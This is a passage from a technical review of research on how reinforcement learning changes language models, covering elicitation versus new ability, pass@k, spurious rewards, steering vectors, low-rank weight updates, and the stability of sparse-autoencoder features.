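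The features may also relate more to answering multiple-choice questions than to general reasoning. All seven tests are multiple choice, and the features come from the token just before the answer. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, while the larger one scored 77.6%. The smaller model may have contained the knowledge to answer many of the questions but handled the format poorly. RL raised its score to 50.5%, and one or two features for selecting an option might account for much of that gain. Shi, Han and colleagues conclude that the base model had the knowledge but did not use it, which would mean that RL strengthened existing features rather than creating new ones.

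### Learning when to use a skill

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests the timing explanation more directly. The researchers build a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the tuned model determines when to intervene. An SAE with only 5 to 15 features first sorts the tuned model's sentences into kinds of reasoning step, such as calculating or breaking a problem down. For each kind, the researchers train a vector that makes the base model take that step.

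Both models then process the same partial answer. If their most likely next tokens match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the SAE identifies the kind of step from the tuned model's activations, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model. In the RL pairs, the hybrid adds a vector on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The table shows the share of the accuracy gap between the base and tuned models that the hybrid recovers.

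| Training of the tuned model | Size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| RL | 1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| RL | 7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| RL | 32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| SFT | 1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| SFT | 8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| SFT | 14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| SFT | 32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
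| SFT, then RL | 32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The RL pairs average 76%. The published abstract gives 11% for SFT, but the four SFT pairs average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only if the mixed model is included. The RL average is much higher either way. At 32 billion parameters, all three tuned models share the same base. Too little steering can't explain the lower SFT average, because the hybrids for the SFT pairs steered more tokens.

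The choice of step also matters. In the two RL pairs where the researchers tested this, picking the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. The multiple-choice experiment needed controls like these.

However, the base model received only the question, while the tuned models were also told to reason step by step, so part of the gap may come from the prompt. The researchers kept the base prompt minimal so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but they did not include a comparison with a base model given a good prompt and no vectors. The share of the gap recovered also falls to about half on the harder MATH problems for the two larger RL models. The other half could come from skills that RL added, or from timing and mixtures of steps that a few vectors cannot reproduce.

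### Problems the base model can already solve

Researchers call it elicitation when training makes a model use more often an ability it already had. A common test gives the base model many attempts. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a problem on a fraction $p$ of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

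If a model has probability $p = 0.02$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 2% in one attempt, 73% in 64 and over 99% in 256. RL could raise $p$ from 0.02 to 0.8, which would greatly increase the model's usual single-attempt score without making any new problem solvable.

Du and colleagues applied the test to 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong on its single most likely answer before RL and got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts at each. It succeeded on 23.5% of attempts on average, so it was already able to solve these problems before RL. But with only 29 problems, the result is statistically compatible with the base model being unable to solve up to about a tenth of such problems.

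Prompting gives similar evidence on easy problems and weaker evidence on harder ones. When Du and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, the base model's score on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the RL model without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model reached 61.4%. Prompting thus recovered 97% of RL's gain on GSM8K and 36% on MATH-500. The feature shifts caused by the examples also had a correlation of 0.46 with those caused by RL, which counts against the view that RL created the shared part.

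The best-known case for elicitation is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base and RL models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found valid reasoning for 24. A model trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions, however, surpassed its base model at every number of attempts.

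Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could have written the RL model's solutions, because it gives them low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over tokens. If the model gives the text's $T$ tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the perplexity is

$$(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{-1/T}.$$

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can stay low even when the base model gives a few decisive tokens very low probabilities. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If five of those probabilities drop to 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.15, but the whole text becomes about 600 trillion times less likely. Since RL changes relatively few token choices, low perplexity is weak evidence that the base model would ever write the solution, much weaker than the pass@k results.

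Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested what those choices contribute, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition. RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The RL model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. The two models preferred different tokens at about 4% of positions, and using the RL model's token at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain.

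Neither result means that RL only made the model's likeliest answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues sampled from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities, which makes likely outputs even likelier. This recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain on MATH-500 in three models, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The timing of words mattered more than sharpening. The RL model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, but when a fixed rule inserted the word into the base model's answers, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

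With 256 attempts per problem, the base and RL models solved about the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%). The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, which is significantly more than the RL model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The RL model's own pass@k may therefore understate the value of its choices, because RL also makes its answers less varied.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model during RL. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the activations. Detection hardly changed across 13 checkpoints. A classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones using activations at the answer token, but barely using those at the reasoning steps. Their first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, though. In the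 run that Du and colleagues studied, most of the growth in features came before step 50, so this comparison would have missed a change that early. A classifier's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a model already has a behaviour, training might bring it out even with an unrelated reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by rewarding answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers.

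The plain policy gradient should not produce such a gain. A random reward is independent of the output, so the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[a]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's limit on each update, which can amplify habits that were already common. Suppose updates stop pushing a token once its probability has moved by 20%. A token at 0.01 stops rising at 0.012 and stops falling at 0.008. A token at 0.9 stops falling at 0.72, but the limit never stops its rise, because the cutoff would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Random pushes can therefore favour tokens that were already likely.

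One such habit in this Qwen model is reasoning by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and these answers were more often correct. This is a clear case of elicitation, but the gains appeared only in certain models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results of this kind to test problems leaking into the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise traces the gains to specific layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. If so, RL would still be eliciting an existing ability, but that ability would be recall rather than mathematical skill.

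A model trained with random rewards would be a valuable control for feature studies. If a feature grew as much under random rewards as under real ones, then strengthening it did not require feedback about correct answers. Neither Shi, Han and colleagues nor Du and colleagues trained such a model.

### Evidence that RL can add ability

The strongest challenge to the elicitation view comes from problems that the base model fails on every attempt. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) collected problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256, and some of them became solvable during RL. Part of this could be chance, because the researchers selected the problems for the base model's failures. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least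 once in the next 256. A second sample from the base model would provide the right baseline.

Another result in the same paper avoids this difficulty. Restricting RL to the problems hardest for the model raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests, while training on easier problems could lower it. The paper concludes that ordinary RL overtrains on problems the model can already solve, which reduces the variety of its answers and hides any new ability. If so, the falling curves that Yue and colleagues report reflect how the training problems were chosen rather than a limit on RL.

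Longer training may matter too. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that prolonged RL can expand what a model can solve. In their own experiments, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They did not report how often the base model could solve the additional problems given many attempts, so better sampling might still explain the gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the base model if training takes account of which problems the model can solve in many attempts.

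The role of model size is less clear. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RL had a large advantage over SFT at 7 billion parameters and a much smaller one at 32 billion. It suggests that RL builds real reasoning ability in small models and mainly improves sampling in large ones. The hybrid experiments suggest the opposite on MATH, where existing skills and better timing explained more of RL's gain in the smaller models. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish new ability from better sampling, because both raise it.

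Even a strategy that RL does teach may be narrow. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training task through RL but fall back on a brittle alternative in harder, unfamiliar domains. Elicitation explains most of the gain from short RL runs on school mathematics, but long runs on problems near or beyond the base model's limit may plausibly teach new skills.

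### Why elicited behaviours are easier to condense

Suppose the base model has 40 features that together carry out a calculation, and one more that starts it. If RL only makes the starting feature fire more often, activating that feature in the base model should reproduce the behaviour, because the other 40 are already there. Ablating it in the RL-trained model should remove RL's gain. If RL had to build the calculation, reproducing the behaviour in the base model would also require adding most of the 40, because the starting feature would have nothing to start.

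Elicitation makes a small feature set more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because deciding when to use an old skill can itself take many features. Reasoning in code is a promising candidate, because RL seems to make one broad choice more frequent. Competition mathematics is less promising. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The answers contained 9,099 tokens where the RL model's choice had changed the text. Three quarters of these changes were ordinary content words. Openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait", together with the prefix "Re-", made up only 2.6%. Nothing in the list resembles a single switch, though many of the changes may be harmless paraphrases.

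If RL taught the model a new skill, ablating one essential part of that skill could break it in the RL model, while adding the same part to the base model would achieve little. The arithmetic features showed this pattern, but this does not establish that arithmetic was a new skill, because RL may only have taught the model to sustain a calculation it could already do.

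## Condensed, compressible or spread out

If RL mostly brings out skills the base model already has, a much smaller change to the base model might bring them out too. Researchers have found many such changes, some tiny. These changes show that a behaviour is compressible, meaning that a small intervention can produce it. The behaviour is condensed only if the RL model itself uses only a few features to produce it.

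Suppose a model works step by step whenever an internal score exceeds 10. The score is 0 in the base model, and RL raises it to 12 by making 200 features contribute 0.06 each. A single vector that adds 12 to the score gives the base model the same behaviour, so the behaviour is compressible. In the RL model, though, ablating any one feature lowers the score only to 11.94, and the model still works step by step. A developer would have to ablate 34 features to stop the behaviour.

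A condensed behaviour is also compressible, because adding its few features to the base model is a small intervention. Failure to find any small intervention would therefore be evidence against condensation, but finding one would not settle whether the behaviour is condensed.

### Small changes that match RL

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used RL to train just 13 numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The numbers enter each weight matrix $W$ through

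$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the main directions of the original matrix, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the $v_i$. The model has 196 such matrices, and several can share the same $v_i$. When training adjusts 13 numbers, apparently about 16 matrices share each one. All 196 matrices still change, so activity can shift throughout the model. The number of trained parameters therefore does not limit how many features become stronger or weaker.

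Some of the 15-point gain may also have little to do with arithmetic. The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in another evaluation in the same paper, so the choice of set-up makes almost as much difference as the training. The average over six mathematics tests in that second set-up is a better guide. It was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion, so training just 13 numbers achieved about 66% of the full gain.

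The RL-trained steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues studied are easier to interpret. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed over half the gap to full fine-tuning, largely by changing the first word of the answer. No layers follow it, so it can only shift the next-token probabilities directly, and the largest shift is towards opening with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. That one word accounts for more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning, about as much as "Alright" did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. This does not show that RL stored mathematical reasoning in a feature for "To". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap.

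Vectors at other layers work differently. The one at the next-to-last layer acts mainly through the final layer's MLP. Besides "To", it promotes words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin a comment in Python code. Training a single vector improved accuracy at most layers, and many of the gains were similar. Yet the effect of an early vector, once it reaches a later layer, is nearly at right angles to the vector trained there. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vectors rely on different mechanisms. At two middle layers, new vectors constrained to be at right angles to the original ones did less well, so direction does matter. But if different small interventions in one model can give similar gains through different mechanisms, the success of any one of them is poor evidence that full RL fine-tuning uses the same mechanism.

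A rank-1 adapter is slightly more flexible than a constant vector. It leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two trained vectors, $W' = W + ab^{\top}$. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $a\,(b^{\top}x)$ to the layer's output. This addition always lies along $a$, but its strength depends on the input. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained such adapters throughout Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) and recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests.

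"Rank 1" here means one direction per weight matrix. With 64 layers and the usual seven matrices in each, that makes 448 directions. Ward and colleagues also trained an SAE on the adapters' activity and found fine-grained features in it, so even this small intervention combines many features. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not RL, to train both the adapters and the fully fine-tuned model to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The result shows that what one model learned by RL can be compressed when another model learns it by SFT.

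Matching an RL model's accuracy may not require RL. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and RL models and found that RL had changed the preferred token at only about 1% to 4% of positions. Replacing the base model's choice with the RL model's wherever the two differed gave exactly the RL model's accuracy. This match is not strong causal evidence, because it was practically guaranteed. Both models always picked their most likely token, so replacing every differing choice reproduces the RL model's answer word for word.

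Akgül and colleagues' other experiments are more informative. They trained an adapter with less than 0.5% of the model's parameters to imitate the RL model on 100 problems, and it matched the RL model's accuracy on two mathematics tests. They also devised ReasonMaxxer, a method that doesn't use RL. It samples answers from the base model, finds the points where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain, and trains the model towards the tokens that led to correct answers. They report that it matches or exceeds full RL after minutes of training on one GPU. Models can evidently reach the same score through quite different training, so equal scores are weak evidence that they work the same way internally.

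### The size of RL's own update

The weights that RL changed are more direct evidence on this question than an intervention designed afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed 5% to 30% of the weights, and that these were spread across the whole model. Almost every weight matrix in every layer changed to a similar degree, apart from the layer normalisation weights, which barely changed. The updates also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

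*The Path Not Taken* measured sparsity again with a threshold scaled to the size of each weight, and found that 8% to 64% of the weights had changed. With a higher learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that sparse updates are not specific to RL. When they fine-tuned a model by SFT on its own correct answers, only about 9% of the weights changed. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed more than 90% of the weights in models that had not first trained on similar text. Sparsity seems to depend mainly on how close the training text is to what the model would have written anyway.

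Training only the weights that changed appears to be sufficient. Mukherjee and colleagues returned to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. The new model matched the fully trained one on the tests and had nearly identical weights. However, changing a few weights can still affect many features.

The high rank of the updates seems to conflict with another finding. Any update $\Delta W$ splits into components of decreasing size:

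$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest component of the RL update to each weight matrix, rescaled it to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the RL models' performance. Models tuned by SFT or by imitating a stronger model needed many more components.

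The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of RL's gains, but the measure defined in the paper is a ratio of accuracies. If the base model scored 60%, the RL model 80% and the reduced model 79.2%, the ratio would be 99%, but the share of the gain recovered would be 96%. That is still very high, but the rescaling matters more. If an update has one component of size 5 and 3,000 of size 1, its total size is $\sqrt{25+3000}=55$, so rescaling multiplies the largest component by 11. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, report that the smaller components hold almost all of the update's total size, and that the largest would be too weak to have an effect without rescaling.

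The largest component therefore points in a useful direction, but at the strength RL gave it, it doesn't produce the whole gain by itself. Cai and colleagues also found that several of the next-largest components improved reasoning substantially when added one at a time. A single component can replace the whole update if amplified, much as feature 136 could when multiplied by 32, but in the RL model many components probably contribute to the gain.

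Models usually perform worse outside mathematics after the smaller components are discarded. Ye and colleagues report that one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and from 78.2% to 74.6% on a test of following instructions. They conclude that the smaller components preserve these abilities. However, the reduced model also scored below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently its starting point, which scored 78.3% and 78.7% without any RL update. Amplifying the largest component may therefore have caused the damage. Adding that component to the starting model at its original strength would help distinguish the two explanations.

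Ye and colleagues also compared a small intervention with full RL. They used GRPO to train a rank-1 adapter and measured its similarity to the largest component of the full update. The similarity was close to zero, but this may not show that the two solutions differ, because the formula in the paper takes the norm of the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices, where the usual cosine similarity takes the sum of its entries. By that formula, two identical matrices with $n$ entries of equal size would score $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.0003 for a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix.

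The paper's angle measurements are more trustworthy. The correct similarity between two rank-1 matrices is the cosine of the angle between their write directions times the cosine of the angle between their read directions. Ye and colleagues found that the adapter and the full update had closer write directions than read directions. If the angles were 60 degrees for writing and 89 for reading, the similarity would be 0.5 × 0.017, or about 0.009. A fair baseline would be the similarity between two full RL runs, because according to *Sparsity Curse*, different RL models do not converge on shared main directions either. The adapter may differ from the full update no more than one full run differs from another.

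### Hesitation and accuracy in a reasoning model

Counting features in the tuned model is a better test of whether a behaviour is condensed. Hu and colleagues did this using transcoder adapters, sparse networks that reproduce the changes fine-tuning made to each layer's MLP. They studied two tuned models: QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained by SFT on the outputs of the RL-trained DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues examined individual features only in the distilled model, so the results below describe reasoning behaviour that originated in RL but that this model learned by imitation.

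The adapter for this model has about 229,000 features across 28 layers. A language model sorted them by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like features of any language model, 37% concerned technical content such as mathematics and code, and only 9% related to the distinctive style of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues also used a stripped-down adapter that kept only the few features needed for coherent output. They added each class to this adapter and removed each class from the full one. Before these changes, the stripped-down adapter averaged 46.5% accuracy and 1,504 tokens per answer over four tests, while the full adapter averaged 55.2% and 7,216 tokens.

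| Class | Features | Accuracy when added (points) | Length when added (tokens) | Accuracy when removed (points) | Length when removed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning style | 16,200 | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical content | 64,500 | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

Removing the reasoning-style features eliminates 77% of the difference in answer length between the full and stripped-down versions. Accuracy depends on a wider range of features. Removing the reasoning-style features removes 2.9 of the 8.7 points that separate the two versions, and removing general-language features lowers accuracy by nearly as much. Hu and colleagues stress that, compared with the other classes, the reasoning-style features affect length more than accuracy. But they also have the largest effect on accuracy, despite being the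 fewest. When added, they contribute at least eight times as much accuracy per feature as either of the other classes. Accuracy is therefore somewhat concentrated, but a developer who monitored only these 16,200 features would miss most of what supports it.

When each of the three classes is added alone, their contributions sum to 6.4 points, less than the 8.7 they contribute together. Some features seem to help only when features from another class are present, so an account of each class on its own would be incomplete.

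Hesitation seems more likely to depend on a small set of features. Hu and colleagues identified 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the prompt's template. Together they make up 2.5% of the dictionary. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Adding both groups to a model with the base model's MLPs restored the full frequency of "wait" and about three quarters of the length. With the template features alone, "wait" appeared only 0.2 times per thousand tokens, and with the word-promoting features alone, 1.5 times, so the behaviour depends on the combination. Changing 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

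This set passes both insertion and removal, which few others in this literature do. It has about 200 features per layer, so it isn't small, but that count includes every feature that met the selection rule, and a few hundred of them might be enough. Hesitation was also largely separable from success. With these features removed, accuracy held steady on three tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition problems.

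Hu and colleagues traced what led the model to write "Wait" after it had correctly answered one such problem. The features that promoted the word drew on the template features and on the base model's own processing. None of the contributing adapter features appeared to check the answer or represent doubt about it. Fine-tuning seems to have added a reflex to hesitate. Any checking would have to come from the base model's own processing, which the adapter doesn't capture.

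To test whether the adapter accurately described the distilled model, they subtracted half of these features' output from the model itself. Its answers also became shorter, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Subtracting the full output made the text incoherent.

For QwQ-32B, the evidence covers only the adapter as a whole. The adapter nearly matched the model's accuracy with as few as 0.3 active features per layer, or about 19 per token across 64 layers. These come from a dictionary of about a million features, so the change is very sparse, but nobody knows how few of those features would be enough to reproduce it. The comparison model was the plain Qwen2.5-32B, so the adapter covers every difference between the two models, whether or not RL caused it.

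### Features for reasoning or for its vocabulary

A much smaller set comes from a search based on words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They chose ten words that are unusually common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and scored each of 65,536 SAE features by how much it fires near them. In simplified notation, the score for feature $i$ is

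$$s_i = p_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{0.7} - p_i^{\text{far}},$$

where $p_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's share of all feature activity within a few tokens of the ten words, $p_i^{\text{far}}$ is its share elsewhere, and $H_i$ runs from 0, if the feature responds to only one of the words, to 1, if it responds to all ten equally. A feature with 2% of the activity near the words and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.015 if it responds to all of them equally and −0.005 if it responds to only one.

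Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of the dictionary, about 200 features, then read examples of each and retained 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. That count depends on a cut-off and on their judgement, and it doesn't measure how many features the model needs for reasoning. Steering gave modest support. The best single feature raised the score on a 30-problem competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems. In a first screening on MATH-500, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points. Galichin and colleagues also report that the features are absent from the base model.

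A feature chosen for firing near "wait" and "perhaps" may simply track those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for features that fire more on reasoning than on ordinary text. They took the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words each feature fires on most into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded.

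A language model then tried to refute the candidates that had not responded. It wrote non-reasoning text that might activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that might stop it from activating. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since a persistent search could probably find exceptions to many useful features. Running the same search on features whose meaning is undisputed, such as one for French text, would show how strict it was.

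One of the dictionaries Ma and colleagues tested had been trained by Galichin and colleagues. Of its top 100 candidate features, 77 responded to inserted words with one dataset and 59 with the other. Ma and colleagues ranked features by their difference in activity between the two kinds of text, not by the vocabulary score, so they did not test the 46 features as a set. But those 46 were chosen because they fire near ten particular words, so they seem, if anything, more likely to depend on words.

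Ma and colleagues also explain why a dictionary might capture words better than reasoning. Suppose the activations on reasoning text contain a cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", and a reasoning component of equal overall size, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each direction has a strength of 0.1, because $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. If the dictionary's directions are at right angles, an L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. Subtracting 0.2 leaves the cue at 0.8 and the whole reasoning component at zero. A researcher would find one clear feature and could easily conclude that the behaviour was condensed, even though half of it was spread over directions the dictionary dropped.

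Steering experiments also distinguish producing the word "wait" from changing the reasoning around it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on the same distilled Llama model and its base model. They collected the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Amplifying features from the first group often made the model repeat only "wait". Several from the second group changed the reasoning, for instance by making the model restart from its original approach, although these examples all come from one prompt.

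Troitskii and colleagues amplified three features from the second group, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. Answers became 21% to 39% longer, and accuracy stayed close to its original 81%. The one feature they tried from the first group lowered accuracy to 61%. Longer answers with more visible reflection are therefore not a reliable sign that steering has improved the reasoning.

### Small agents in which every unit can be checked

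In a small enough network, researchers can count active units without training a dictionary. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari games such as Pong. An image-processing network turns the screen into 3,136 numbers, which pass through two layers of 64 neurons before the agent chooses a move. RL trained the whole network in some agents and only the later layers in others, where Norton froze the image network at random weights.

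In the simplest version of Pong, agents with a frozen image network used only one to three of the 64 neurons in the first layer, and those neurons were enough to play the game. Agents that trained the whole network used 55 to 64 according to the abstract, or 58 to 64 according to the detailed results. Agents with a frozen network used 5 to 11 neurons when the game sometimes repeated their previous move, which prevents them from memorising a fixed sequence. They also used more neurons in more complex games, reaching 42 in Space Invaders.

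Removing all the active neurons reduced every Pong agent to the worst possible score, −21. This result can't distinguish a condensed behaviour from a spread-out one. The inactive neurons output almost nothing, so removing the active ones cuts off nearly everything that passes through the layer. In the fully trained agents, all 64 neurons were active, so removing them switched off the whole layer. Condensed and spread-out behaviours differ here in the number of active neurons, but that number depends on where and how one counts.

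In the second layer, the same frozen agents that used 5 to 11 neurons in the first used 46 to 57. Norton also measured the effective number of dimensions in that layer with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the activity along its main directions. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. The three frozen agents had ratios between 9.6 and 13.7. The two best fully trained agents had ratios of 11.4 and 12.6, although every one of their neurons was active. By this measure, their activity was no more spread out than that of the frozen agents.

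A few neurons can also do a lot of computation. Each neuron in the first layer takes all 3,136 outputs of the image network as input, so three neurons have about 9,400 weights. When the image network is frozen, those weights have to extract everything the agent needs from random features. When RL also trains the image network, it can change the features, and the information ends up spread over almost the whole layer. RL fine-tuning of a language model normally updates every layer, as in the fully trained agents. However, it starts from useful features learned in pretraining, which neither kind of Pong agent had.

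## Reliably: across dictionaries, runs, tasks and model sizes

Most feature counts in this literature come from one dictionary, trained once, on one RL run. To control a behaviour through a feature set, a developer would need the same features to reappear when someone trains another dictionary, repeats the RL run or switches to another algorithm. Those features would also need to account for the behaviour at later checkpoints, on other tasks and in larger models. No study has checked all of this for a single behaviour.

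### Training the dictionary again

The mildest test changes only the random weights from which the dictionary starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs this way, on the same activations in the same order. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries so that the directions agreed as closely as possible overall, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it on both sides. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

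Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small research model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still be missing from a second SAE.

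Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, took one as the reference, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the reference dictionary, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in dictionary $k$. The average was about 0.75, but relatively few features were close to that value. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

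The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, punctuation and formatting. This is a concern for RL studies because feature 136 in the tool-use model responds to a template, and the features that grew most in the mathematics run respond to paragraph breaks and delimiters. The parallel is loose, since unstable features in GPT-2 were also rarer than stable ones, whereas paragraph breaks are common. Removing unstable features did little damage to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But they averaged the effect over general text, where removing a feature for something as rare as a tool call would hardly change the average.

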